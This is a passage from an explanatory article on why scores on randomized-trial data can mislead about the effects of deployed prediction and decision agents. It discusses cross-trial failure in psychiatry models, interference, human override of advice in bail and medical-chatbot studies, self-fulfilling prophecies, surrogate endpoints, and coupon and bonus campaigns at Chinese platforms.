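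The models used 217 predictors, including symptoms, blood tests and the assigned treatment, to predict which patients would be in remission after four weeks. Chekroud and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on patients who were in remission and its accuracy on those who were not. Guessing gives 0.50.

| Patients used for the test | Average balanced accuracy | Tests better than chance |
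|---|---|---|
| The same patients used to build the model | 0.72 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial | 0.60 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients from the fifth trial, with a model built on the other four | 0.54 | 2 of 5 |

The pattern was the same with other definitions of improvement and with a random forest, a more flexible model. Chekroud and colleagues suggest three explanations. The patients may have differed too much between trials, the trials may not have recorded the most informative facts, or outcomes may depend on features of a trial, such as its recruitment procedures. A model built on a single trial can't learn the effect of a feature that was the same for every patient in that trial.

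Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that the models may have failed because they had too many useless predictors. They mixed together patients from 18 placebo-controlled trials in the same data archive, so differences between trials could not explain a poor result. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), a random forest had a balanced accuracy of 0.61. Adding 104 columns of random numbers lowered it to 0.53. For the type of model that Chekroud and colleagues mainly used, adding 184 such columns lowered balanced accuracy from 0.58 to 0.54.

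With the shorter list of predictors, a combination of five models reached 0.63 on held-out patients and 0.68 on three further trials. When Hieronymus and colleagues left out each of the 18 trials in turn, the results for 16 of them were within the range expected from chance. They don't rule out that differences between trials contributed to the original failure, and they call their models far from clinically useful. The models may mainly have identified patients whose symptoms were already close to the cutoff for remission.

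Useless predictors alone don't explain why the original models did better within a trial than across trials, even though the models built on four trials had far more patients to learn from. But Chekroud and colleagues chose the best of 400 model settings using the same cross-validation that gave the 0.60. Picking the highest score tends to pick a lucky one (the winner's curse), which may explain part of the fall to 0.54.

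A later test was more successful. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* (Coutts, Mena and colleagues, 2025) used two trials, one of 594 people with established schizophrenia and one of 323 people in their first episode of psychosis. After three months, 30.5% of the first group and 67.8% of the second were in remission. A model built on the first group had a balanced accuracy of 69.0% in that group and 63.5% in the second. A model built on the second group had a balanced accuracy of 62.4% in that group and 65.7% in the first. Accuracy differed by sex, ethnicity and drug, so a good overall score could hide poor results for some patients.

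A model therefore doesn't always drop to chance performance when it is moved to another trial, but an evaluator who holds out random patients from one trial can't tell whether it will. All three studies also scored predictions of remission, not decisions.

### Effects that last

The pandemic probably made patients in the second kidney trial sicker. Such a change in overall outcomes doesn't necessarily change the effect of an alert, but it can change what an agent does. For example, an agent that alerts for every patient with a predicted risk above 20% will send more alerts when everyone is sicker.

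The effect can also change after the trial. Suppose that during the trial, a discount brings in five extra sales per 100 customers and costs as much as the profit on two sales. If a rival then starts a similar discount and the effect falls to one extra sale, an agent that keeps offering the discount will lose money, even though offering it was right during the trial.

Random splits hide this problem because both parts contain records from every month. The evaluator should instead build the agent on the earlier records and score it on the later ones. The first kidney trial ran long enough for such a test. Chekroud and colleagues also recommend testing models on later patients from the same health system, but warn that a model that passes may still fail elsewhere.

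No split of old records can reveal a change that happens after the trial ends. A company can watch for one by continuing to assign actions at random to a small share of customers after it deploys the agent. Some of those customers get a worse action, but the company gets new trial data for as long as it uses the agent.

### Interference

Suppose a town has 10,000 job seekers and 5,000 vacancies, and a trial gives half of the job seekers coaching. 55% of the coached job seekers find a job, compared with 45% of the others, so coaching appears to raise the chance of finding a job by 10 percentage points. An agent that recommends coaching for everyone would not raise employment, because there would still be only 5,000 jobs.

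To describe this, write Y(a, s) for the outcome of a person who gets action a when a share s of people get the treatment. The trial estimates

E[Y(1, ½)] − E[Y(0, ½)] = 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10,

but the effect of giving everyone coaching is

E[Y(1, 1)] − E[Y(0, 0)] = 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

Randomly giving half of the town's job seekers access to the agent would produce the same error, because the control group would lose jobs to those with access. The study would have to randomize whole towns instead. Comparing towns is less precise than comparing individuals, since even a large study has few towns.

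Scarce clinic places have a similar effect. Suppose a trial refers 50 patients a month to a clinic with 100 places, and each referral raises the chance of recovery by 8 points. If an agent refers 400 patients a month, only a quarter can get a place, and the average gain per referral falls to 2 points. Interference can also make a trial underestimate an effect, as when a vaccine protects the unvaccinated people in the control group.

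Ai and colleagues make the usual assumption that one user's bonus doesn't affect another user's outcome. Even when this is true, a shared budget makes one user's action depend on other users. If more high-ranking users arrive than in the trial, the money runs out sooner and a lower-ranked user gets no bonus. An evaluator can allow for this by running the whole allocation, including the budget, on a realistic set of users.

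A trial can detect interference in outcomes only if the share of people treated varies. In the example, 45% of people without coaching find a job when half the town gets it, and 50% do when nobody gets it. A trial that coaches different shares of people in different towns could measure that difference, which a trial in one town could not.

### Coupons that move sales between sellers

He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CanniUplift*, studied interference on the shopping platforms of the Chinese company Alibaba, where many sellers compete for the same customers. They give the example of a user who means to buy a $90 item but gets a $5 coupon from a different seller and buys a $30 item there instead. The seller with the coupon records a gain, while sales on the platform fall by $60. For a coupon from seller j,

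change in platform sales = change in j's sales + change in all other sellers' sales.

The usual models leave out the second term because they estimate the change in each seller's sales separately. When He and colleagues added up such a model's estimates for all the sellers linked to a user, the total was about 35% higher than the effect observed online. Nobody could observe how much each coupon took from other sellers, so some of the excess may be ordinary prediction error.

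Their model, CanniUplift, also predicts each user's spending at every candidate seller and penalizes the total if it differs from what the user spent on the platform. If one seller's gain is usually another's loss, predicting large gains for both makes the total too high. A second part of the model separates purchases that used the coupon from those that didn't. About a quarter of the purchases by users who had been sent a coupon were made without it, and many of these users might have bought anyway.

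He and colleagues compared CanniUplift with the best of the existing models they tested, first on logged data and then on live users:

| Test | Measure | Previous model | CanniUplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, ranking user–seller pairs | AUUC | 0.744 | 0.769 |
| | Qini | 0.297 | 0.314 |
| Offline, ranking users | AUUC | 0.794 | 0.849 |
| | Qini | 0.319 | 0.348 |
| Live, October 5–12, 2025 | Extra platform sales | baseline | +4.08% |
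| | Marketing cost | baseline | −2.45% |
| | Extra sales per unit of cost | baseline | +6.69% |

For the live test, He and colleagues describe the baseline only as the model then in production. By itself, the constraint on total spending raised the AUUC from 0.794 to 0.826 for ranking users, but only from 0.744 to 0.751 for ranking user–seller pairs. We would expect this difference if the constraint corrects for sales that move between sellers, because only a user's total spending includes both one seller's gain and the other's loss.

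The offline and live tests both favored CanniUplift, which is encouraging, but this is a single comparison, and He and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the live results. The offline scores don't predict the number of extra sales, so the live test can't show how accurate they were in that respect. The scores also have a causal meaning only if the platform assigned the logged coupons at random.

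A platform can avoid much of this problem by randomizing users rather than user–seller pairs and counting everything each user spends. Sales that move between sellers then stay within one user's total. Users may still compete for limited stock, and an eight-day test can't distinguish extra purchases from purchases made early. He and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not account for this shift in timing.

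### Can an evaluator do without these assumptions?

Yan argues that an evaluator needs neither positivity nor the absence of interference. Yan's method picks agents at random and trains an "evaluation model" to predict each agent's result from its parameters and some simple test scores. The evaluation model can predict the result of the agent a user cares about even if the random draw never picked that agent. Yan's error bounds require the evaluation model's errors to be independent, identically distributed and zero on average.

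The assumption that errors are identically distributed takes the place of positivity. Random sampling guarantees that the next randomly drawn agent resembles the earlier ones, but not that an agent somebody has chosen, perhaps for its high score, does too. Suppose the evaluation model is off by 0.01 in either direction for 99% of agents and by 0.3 for the other 1%. Its mean squared error is about 0.001, so with unlimited data Yan's bound on the mean squared error of a difference between two agents is about 0.002. For two agents from the unusual 1%, with independent errors, the true mean squared error of the difference is 0.18. The bound covers them only if we assume that the evaluation model is as accurate for them as for the rest, which is the kind of extrapolation assumption that evaluators use positivity to avoid.

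Interference creates a different problem. Yan treats a result as a function of the agent, the conditions and other random influences, which can include the actions that other people get. Yan's assumptions therefore allow interference, but only if other people's actions follow the same distribution in the deployment as in the experiment. In the town with 5,000 vacancies, a model that predicts a 55% chance of a job with coaching and 45% without it makes errors on the trial data that average zero and are almost independent. It would pass Yan's checks on that data but would be wrong once everyone got coaching.

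Yan tried the method in 12 scenarios. Interference does no harm in 11 of them, because the result there is an agent's prediction score on held-out data, and scoring one agent doesn't change another's score. It becomes a problem when the score stands in for a deployment in which people compete for jobs, beds or customers. In the twelfth scenario, stock trading, Yan's best evaluation model reduced the root-mean-square error in predicted returns from 3.07 to 0.53. However, it failed the checks for bias and identical distribution in all five repetitions, and Yan accepts that the error bound does not apply there. The model was trained on earlier trading days and predicted later ones, so changes in the market may explain the failures.

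## When people decide what to do with the agent's output

The estimates so far mostly assume that people carry out the agent's choices. Most deployed agents only advise, and a doctor, judge or patient decides what to do. The effect of deploying such an agent depends on which decisions its advice changes.

### From the record to the outcome

An agent that advises a doctor affects patients through a chain with three links:

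record → agent's output → doctor's action → outcome.

An evaluator can test the first link by running the agent on old records. A randomized trial provides evidence about the third, because it shows what happened to similar patients with and without treatment. But the trial assigned treatments at random instead of letting doctors choose, and no doctor saw the agent's advice, so the trial's records can't show how doctors would respond to that advice.

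Let D(1) be the doctor's decision with the agent's advice and D(0) the decision without it, where 1 means treatment and 0 means none. If the advice affects patients only through treatment, the deployment effect is

E[(D(1) − D(0)) · (Y(1) − Y(0))].

The first factor is zero for every patient whose treatment the advice doesn't change. The trial gives the average of the second factor for each kind of patient, but no information about the first.

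Suppose an agent recommends a drug for 30% of patients, none of whom would get it now. The drug raises the chance of recovery by 20 points for two-thirds of them and lowers it by 10 points for the rest. The agent's records don't distinguish these two groups, but doctors at the bedside may notice something that does. The estimate from the trial is an average gain of 3 points across all patients, whatever the doctors do. The actual gain could be anywhere from −1 to 4 points:

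| Doctors' response to the recommendations | Gain across all patients |
|---|---|
| Follow all of them | 3.0 points |
| Follow a random half | 1.5 points |
| Follow only those that help | 4.0 points |
| Follow only those that harm | −1.0 points |

Compliance can also reverse the ranking of two agents. If one agent would gain 3 points with full compliance and another would gain 2, but doctors follow a random 40% of the first agent's advice and a random 80% of the second's, the gains are 1.2 and 1.6 points.

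When a trial randomizes the advice itself, as the first kidney trial did with its alerts, its results reflect how doctors responded, but only to the system it tested.

### Advice to judges in Wisconsin

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzed a trial of advice to a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin. At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge either releases the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or sets cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. A coin flip decided whether the judge saw the recommendation.

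The analysis covers 1,891 first-arrest cases and counts two kinds of error: setting cash bail for someone who would have committed no new crime on a signature bond, and granting a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime. The first kind is hard to count because once the judge has set cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond.

Randomization still lets an evaluator measure the change in these errors. Suppose that in each group, 750 of every 1,000 people would commit no new crime on a signature bond. If the judge grants one to 600 of them without the recommendation and to 580 with it, the recommendation has caused 20 more unnecessary bail decisions. The evaluator can get the 600 and the 580 from the records and doesn't need to know the 750, because it is the same in both groups and cancels out.

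The judge went against the recommendation in roughly 30% of cases. Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement by about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0) but did not significantly change either kind of error.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the formula would have done without a judge. No group in the trial had its bail set automatically, so they could only calculate a range for the difference between the formula and the judge. The range showed that the formula alone would have set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. For releases followed by a new crime, the difference was generally not significant. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each person, gave similar results.

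Whether the judge or the formula is better depends on how much each error matters. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail decision counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data didn't show which was better, and the formula wasn't clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

An evaluator who scored the formula as if the court always followed it would therefore have predicted more unnecessary bail. In the actual deployment, the judge's decisions changed so little that no such increase was detectable. The judge also did not reliably know when to disregard the formula. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that showing the recommendation only in the most suitable cases, mainly those with many risk factors, would cut the error rate by just one percentage point.

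These are interim results from about 40% of the cases in the trial. The definition of a correct decision is also narrow. It counts cash bail as correct for anyone who would otherwise commit a crime, whether or not bail would prevent it.

### The public and medical chatbots

The formula did better in court than it had seemed to do by itself. Medical chatbots have shown the opposite pattern, with excellent results alone and poor ones when the public used them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in Britain to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations, such as having a sudden severe headache. Participants chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant. The study randomly assigned them to use either one of three language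 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a health website.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with a model, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

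The transcripts show two points at which the models' advantage disappeared. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, partly because participants left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, participants left about half of the correct suggestions out of their answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones.

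This study compares benchmark scores, not scores on trial data, with results when people use the agent. Doctors decided the right answers, and the scenarios involved no randomly assigned treatments or real patients' outcomes. The study therefore can't show how well a score on trial data predicts results in deployment. It does show how much can go wrong when people interact with an agent, and a score on trial data also leaves out that interaction.

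One of these steps, deciding what to tell the agent, comes before it produces anything. In a trial, staff usually collect each patient's record in a standard form, but a member of the public has to decide what to type. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's own account and a prepared case the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients that the paper cites, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough for the doctor to reach the diagnosis that was eventually accepted in 66 cases.

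Bean and colleagues collected their data in 2024, and much more capable models are now available. These may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but tests without users can't show whether they are. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models on how urgently patients needed care. The models were right 63.6% of the time on cases written like exam questions and 70.1% of the time on cases written like patient messages, so the format affects scores even when no real user is involved.

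Simulated users can be a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did. The simulated patients also did well in different scenarios than people did, so a developer could not have used the simulation to find which cases needed work.

### Predicting the effect of an updated model

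A hospital system that has already tested one model in a randomized deployment knows how its doctors responded to that model. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) worked out how much such a trial can reveal about a new version of the model. In the trials they consider, whole hospitals or groups of clinicians are randomly assigned to different models or to no model.

They describe two difficulties. One is that a model's output for a given patient is usually fixed, so some outputs never occur for some kinds of patient. If the old model alerted doctors only when a patient's risk score was above 0.8, and the new one alerts them above 0.6, nobody knows what an alert does for patients between 0.6 and 0.8. The other difficulty is trust, because the same alert may have less effect if it comes from a model that doctors have learned to ignore.

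Randomizing the alerts would solve the first problem but make the second worse. A system that alerts for arbitrary patients has a very high false-alarm rate, so a trial of it would measure the effect of alerts that doctors have good reason to ignore.

Chen and Oberst represent trust by a single measure of the model's performance, such as its accuracy or false-alarm rate. They assume that the outcome depends on the patient, the output and this number, and add three further assumptions:

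- For the same patient and output, better performance never makes the outcome worse.
- A neutral output, such as no alert, has the same result whichever model produced it, and the same result as having no model.
- Outcomes lie between known limits, such as 0 for death and 1 for survival.

These assumptions give a range for the new model's value. For patients who get no alert from the new model, the evaluator uses the outcomes of similar patients who had no alert in the trial. For patients who do get an alert, outcomes after the same alert in the trial give a lower limit if it came from a less accurate model and an upper limit if it came from a more accurate one. If a trial model was as accurate as the new one, outcomes after its alerts give the exact value. If no trial model alerted for such patients, the only limits are the known ones of 0 and 1.

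Chen and Oberst illustrate this with a simulated trial of four equally common types of patient. One group of hospitals had no alerts. A second had a model that alerted only for type 2, and a third had a model that alerted for types 3 and 4. The evaluator wants to compare two new models, a "broad" one that alerts for types 2, 3 and 4 and a "high-risk" one that alerts for types 1 and 2. Both are more accurate at predicting the disease than the models in the trial. With unlimited data, the ranges for survival are:

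| Patient type | Chance of disease | Survival without alert | Survival with alert in the trial | Broad model | High-risk model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.30 | never tried | 0.30 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.94 to 1 | 0.94 to 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.84 to 1 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.74 to 1 | 0.20 |
| Average | | 0.30 | | 0.70 to 0.83 | 0.36 to 0.63 |

The high-risk model predicts the disease correctly for 62.5% of patients and the broad model for only 47.5%. But the broad model's range lies entirely above the high-risk model's, so the evaluator can tell that the broad model is better without deploying either. The lower limit of its range is also well above the 0.57 that the best model in the trial achieved. In the simulation, doctors already watch the type 1 patients closely, so an alert adds little for them.

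Most of the uncertainty about the high-risk model comes from type 1, for which no model in the trial sent an alert. If the evaluator assumes that an alert never lowers survival, the model's lower limit rises from 0.36 to 0.44. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models in one trial, with different outputs and a range of reasonable accuracies, so fewer combinations remain untried.

Testing several models also lets researchers check the assumptions about trust, again using patients for whom two models agree. If neither model sends an alert, these patients should do equally well in both groups. If both models send an alert, patients in the more accurate model's group should do at least as well as those in the other group. These comparisons can refute the assumptions but can't prove that they will hold for the next model.

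The most questionable assumption is that better performance never hurts. Doctors who trust an accurate model may stop checking its alerts. When an alert is wrong, they may then harm a patient by giving treatment, whereas they would have examined the patient more carefully if the alert had come from a worse model. A single number also can't represent a model that doctors trust for some patients but not others, as Chen and Oberst acknowledge.

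### Accurate models that do harm

When people act on predictions, they change the outcomes and therefore the data used to check the predictions. In the earlier example of palliative radiotherapy, a doctor withholds treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) calls this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. Using the model makes some patients worse off, but the model's ROC-AUC stays the same or rises.

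Suppose half of the patients have slow-growing tumors and half have fast-growing ones, and everyone currently gets radiotherapy. Radiotherapy does nothing for the survival of the first half but doubles that of the second. A model predicts survival from the tumor's growth rate, and the hospital decides to treat only patients with a good prognosis:

| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
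| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumors | 60% (treated) | 60% (treated) |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumors | 40% (treated) | 20% (untreated) |
| Survival of all patients | 50% | 40% |
| ROC-AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

One patient in ten dies because of the new rule, yet the model appears to perform better. It now separates survivors from non-survivors more clearly because the hospital stopped giving an effective treatment to the patients with the worse prognosis.

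A helpful model can also appear to fail. In the earlier hospital example, half of the patients have a 40% risk of a bad outcome and the other half have a 10% risk, so a model based on severity has an ROC-AUC of 0.70. If doctors start giving the high-risk half a preventive treatment that cuts their risk to 15%, bad outcomes fall from 25% to 12.5% overall, but the ROC-AUC falls to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only this score might withdraw a model that had halved bad outcomes.

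A model is calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if its use left treatment unchanged or changed it only where the change had no effect. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but 20% of them survived after deployment. Poor calibration after deployment is therefore a warning that something changed, though the cause could also be a change in the patients or in other care.

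Their proofs cover a simple setting, in which the hospital previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. They also simulated a range of treatment effects in this setting and found that harmful prophecies can occur even when the effects aren't extreme.

A trial randomizing radiotherapy would have exposed the mistake in advance. In its records, survival would be 20 percentage points higher with treatment for fast-growing tumors and no different for slow-growing ones, so the estimated value would be 40% for the hospital's rule and 50% for treating everyone. An agent that correctly predicts the outcome under each action stays correct when doctors change whom they treat, provided the actions keep the same effects. The problem arises with models that predict outcomes under current care, because deployment changes that care.

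### A control group as a clean test set

Hospitals often still want to know how well a model predicts what would happen without intervention. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2026) studied this problem in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, using predictions of which patients will return to the hospital soon after discharge. If nurses phone the patients at highest risk and prevent some readmissions, the model appears to have raised false alarms. Leaving everyone who got a call out of the evaluation doesn't help, because that removes mainly high-risk patients.

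A randomized control group solves this. Its members are a random sample of all the patients, and nobody phones them, so their outcomes show how well the model predicts readmission without the calls. However, the evaluator ignores the rest of the data. In a trial of such calls at Michigan Medicine, only 642 of the 1,518 patients were in the control group.

Chen and colleagues developed a way to use the phoned patients as well. A second model estimates each phoned patient's risk of readmission without a call. A patient with an estimated risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a readmitted patient and 0.7 of a patient who stayed out of the hospital. Another version takes the phoned patients' actual outcomes and corrects them for the estimated effect of the calls. The final score combines the average of these two versions with the score from the control group.

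They used the Michigan trial to compare a newer risk model from the software company Epic with an older index called LACE. An 80% chance of detecting that Epic's model was better required a trial of more than 1,000 patients when using only the control group, but about 200 with the new method.

That saving needs some caution, because the 80% is the chance of declaring Epic's model better, and a biased method can do that often too. Averaging the scores of the phoned and unphoned patients, which Chen and colleagues prove is biased, needed only about 500 patients to reach 80%. Better evidence comes from their test on 15,806 urinary infections, where laboratory results showed whether each infection resisted each of two antibiotics. This let them hide one result per patient and compare each method's ranking of the models with the true ranking. With samples of up to 1,000 patients, the new method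 ranked the models more accurately than using the control group alone.

A clean test set of this kind still measures only how well a model predicts. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a randomized deployment among caregivers to learn whether using the model improves outcomes.

### Automating or enforcing the decision

Trial-data scores avoid part of this problem when the agent acts directly instead of advising someone who can override it. If a shop's software sends the coupons itself, no employee decides whether to follow the agent's output. Customers may still ignore the coupons, but customers in the trial could too, so the estimated effect already includes that.

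A clinic can achieve something similar with a protocol that requires staff to follow the agent. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial design called BRIDGE that relies on such a protocol. When a new risk model replaces one that has already been through a trial, investigators reuse the records of patients whom both models classify as high-risk and recruit enough new patients to cover those whom only the new model flags. In simulated trials of breast cancer screening, this cut the number of new patients by 46.6% and saved over $2.8 million.

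The saving depends on how much the models agree. Of the 5% of mammograms that the Mirai model rated highest-risk, 46.6% were also in the top 5% for an earlier model that predicted cancer, but only 2.5% were in the top 5% for a model that predicted breast density. The design also requires patients with the same prediction to get the same care, whichever model produced it. Nercessian and colleagues therefore assume that clinicians comply, and they advise investigators to check how often clinicians overrode the model in the earlier trial. Chen and Oberst get wider ranges, partly because they allow trust to differ between models.

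Enforcing the agent's output doesn't help if the record is wrong or incomplete, as it was in many of the public's conversations with the chatbots. It also discards anything the user knows that the agent doesn't. In the drug example at the start of this section, doctors who rejected the harmful recommendations gained 4 points instead of 3, and in Dane County automating decisions would have led to more unnecessary bail. In some settings the law requires a person to decide.

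An evaluator could measure how people respond to the agent's advice separately from the effect of treatment. Doctors could make treatment decisions on past cases, with the agent's advice shown for a random half. For each kind of patient, the evaluator could then multiply the change in the treatment rate by the treatment effect from the trial. If advice raises the treatment rate by 20 percentage points among patients who gain an average of 10 points from treatment, the estimated average gain for that group is 2 points. This costs much less than a full deployment, but it assumes that the patients whose treatment changes benefit as much as others of their kind. Doctors may also respond differently to advice about a real patient than to advice about a case on a screen.

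## Incentive and pricing campaigns scored on trial data and then deployed

Discounts and bonuses on online platforms are a favorable case for trial-data scores. Software issues them, so no one can overrule the agent as a doctor or judge might in other settings, and a company can deploy an agent on the same platform where it ran the trial, with the same discounts. The Chinese companies Kuaishou and Meituan have each scored agents on trial data and then run several of them live. Yan cites their papers, among others, as evidence that performance on trial data correlates with performance after random deployment.

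### What a convincing test would need

To measure that correlation, researchers need a trial score and a deployment result for each of many agents. The sample size is the number of agents, not the number of customers. If ten agents show a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.95. With 50 agents, it runs from 0.67 to 0.88. Three agents will finish in the predicted order by chance one time in six, and two agents half the time.

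Noise makes the correlation look weaker than it is. Let s be an agent's score and d its deployment effect, both without measurement error. If the errors in the two measurements are independent of each other and of the true values, then

observed correlation = corr(s, d) · √(R_s · R_d),

where R_s is the share of the variation in measured scores that comes from real differences between agents, and R_d is the same share for measured deployment effects. If noise accounts for half of the variation in each, a true correlation of 0.8 will look like 0.4. Researchers can estimate the noise from the standard errors and divide by the square root to correct for it. The correction matters most when the agents are similar, because the real differences between them are then small.

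A company that deploys only its highest-scoring agents makes the score look less useful than it is, because those agents' scores hardly differ. If scores and deployment effects follow normal distributions with a correlation of 0.8 among all agents, the correlation among the top-scoring tenth is only about 0.48. Selective publication tends to have the opposite effect. If a team publishes only when its new agent wins both on trial data and in deployment, the published tests will agree more often than tests in general. The best design would therefore fix the list of agents in advance, include some with poor scores, and report every result.

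### Surrogates that mislead

A trial score plays the same role as a surrogate endpoint in medicine, a quick measurement, such as blood pressure, that researchers use in place of a slower outcome, such as death. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition for a valid surrogate. Once we know a patient's surrogate measurement, also knowing which treatment the patient got must not help us predict the outcome. For agents, this means that any two agents with the same trial score have the same expected deployment effect. An agent that slows down the app could violate the condition, since its trial score would not reflect the delay.

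A correlation between surrogate and outcome is much weaker than Prentice's condition. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991, gave some patients one of two such drugs, encainide or flecainide, and others a placebo. The drugs had already reduced the surrogate, irregular beats, in all of these patients. Yet the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs, with 63 deaths among 755 patients, compared with 26 among 743 on placebo.

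Such a reversal is possible because a treatment can affect the outcome in other ways:

change in outcome = b · (change in surrogate) + other effects.

Even if b is positive, the outcome gets worse when the other effects are negative and large enough. Suppose a new agent scores two points higher in the trial, and each point adds one sale per 100 customers. If the agent also slows down the app, and the delay loses three sales per 100 customers, the company makes one fewer sale per 100 customers overall.

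A high correlation across agents can also hide a negative one among the agents that a company is choosing between. In this invented example, the correlation across all six agents is 0.79:

| Agent | Trial score | Gain after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule A | 1 | 2.0 |
| Simple rule B | 2 | 1.5 |
| Simple rule C | 3 | 1.0 |
| Learned model D | 5 | 5.0 |
| Learned model E | 6 | 4.5 |
| Learned model F | 7 | 4.0 |

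The score correctly shows that the learned models are better than the simple rules. But a company that used it to choose among the three learned models would pick the worst one.

Medical statisticians therefore check across many trials whether the treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also had larger effects on the outcome. The equivalent for agents is to compare trial scores with deployment effects across many agents, and separately within each kind of agent.

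### Two of Yan's sources deploy no agents

Yan cites five works for the correlation. Two of them could not have measured it, because they contain no deployments.

Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen (2021), in *How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods*, test methods for estimating treatment effects from non-randomized records. They start with a randomized trial and remove records so that treatment is no longer random. For each person, they draw a new action with a probability that depends on a trait such as age, and keep the person's record only if the trial assigned that action. In a 50/50 trial, this discards about half of the records and leaves data in which the trait affects who got treated. A good method should still recover the average effect measured in the full trial.

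Gentzel and colleagues applied seven methods to 37 datasets from trials, computer systems, simulators and partly synthetic sources. The methods performed about equally well on most of the trial data but differed much more on data with synthetic outcomes. An evaluator who used only synthetic data might therefore find a ranking of methods that does not appear in real trials. But the study measured errors in estimated average effects, and nobody used the methods to make decisions about new people.

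*Evaluation Methods and Measures for Causal Learning Algorithms* (Cheng, Guo and colleagues, 2022) surveys the metrics, datasets and procedures that researchers use to test causal methods. It is a useful catalog but gives little support to the idea that accurate predictions lead to good results after deployment. When discussing validation on non-randomized data, Cheng and colleagues warn that cross-validation improves predictive accuracy but "says nothing about causality."

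Yan also acknowledges that researchers still need to collect outcomes, such as deaths, from agents deployed at random. The other three works report live tests that measure sales and viewing rather than health.

### Bonuses at Kuaishou

In a two-week trial on 0.1% of the traffic of Kuaishou's video app, Ai and colleagues randomly assigned bonuses of different sizes and measured how long users spent on the campaign. They used records of more than 100,000 visits to compare six ways of allocating a limited bonus budget. Their own agent, a causal forest that estimates the effects of all bonus sizes together, had the highest estimated gain at every budget they tried.

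Ai and colleagues then deployed three of the six agents under the same budget for a little over two weeks, with a control group that got no bonuses. On the last day, users in the new agent's group spent 7.79% more time on the campaign than the control group. The gain was 6.87% for an agent based on a causal tree and 5.31% for one that used a separate causal forest for each bonus size. They call this order "basically consistent" with the offline results.

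The highest scorer also won the live test, which would happen by chance one time in three. Live tests are expensive, so Ai and colleagues used the offline and simulation results to choose which agents to deploy, and it is unknown how the other three would have done. In one deployed agent, they replaced the optimizer meant for the separate forests with their own because the original could not handle the full set of users. They give no confidence intervals for the final-day gains.

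They also admit that users often tell each other about bonuses, so one user's bonus may affect another's behavior. For example, a user in the control group who hears about other people's bonuses might lose interest in the campaign, which would make all three agents look better than they are.

### Meituan's first test

Meituan's food-delivery app lets restaurants and shops offer money off orders above a certain size. In Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022), *Direct Heterogeneous Causal Learning for Resource Allocation Problems in Marketing*, the agent decides how large each shop's discount should be on a given day, within a total budget. The usual agents work in two steps: a model predicts the orders and cost for each discount, and an optimizer then picks the discounts. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the optimizer magnifies errors in the predictions. Their agent directly estimates how many extra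 orders each extra unit of spending would bring if a shop moved up to the next discount:

return on the next step = (extra orders) / (extra cost).

If raising a shop's discount from ¥1 to ¥2 brings in three more orders and costs ¥6, the return is half an order per yuan. The agent keeps raising a shop's discount as long as the return is above a cutoff, which it sets so that the total cost meets the budget. This works only if each increase brings a lower return than the last. In a later paper, Meituan researchers noted that returns do not always fall this way in marketing.

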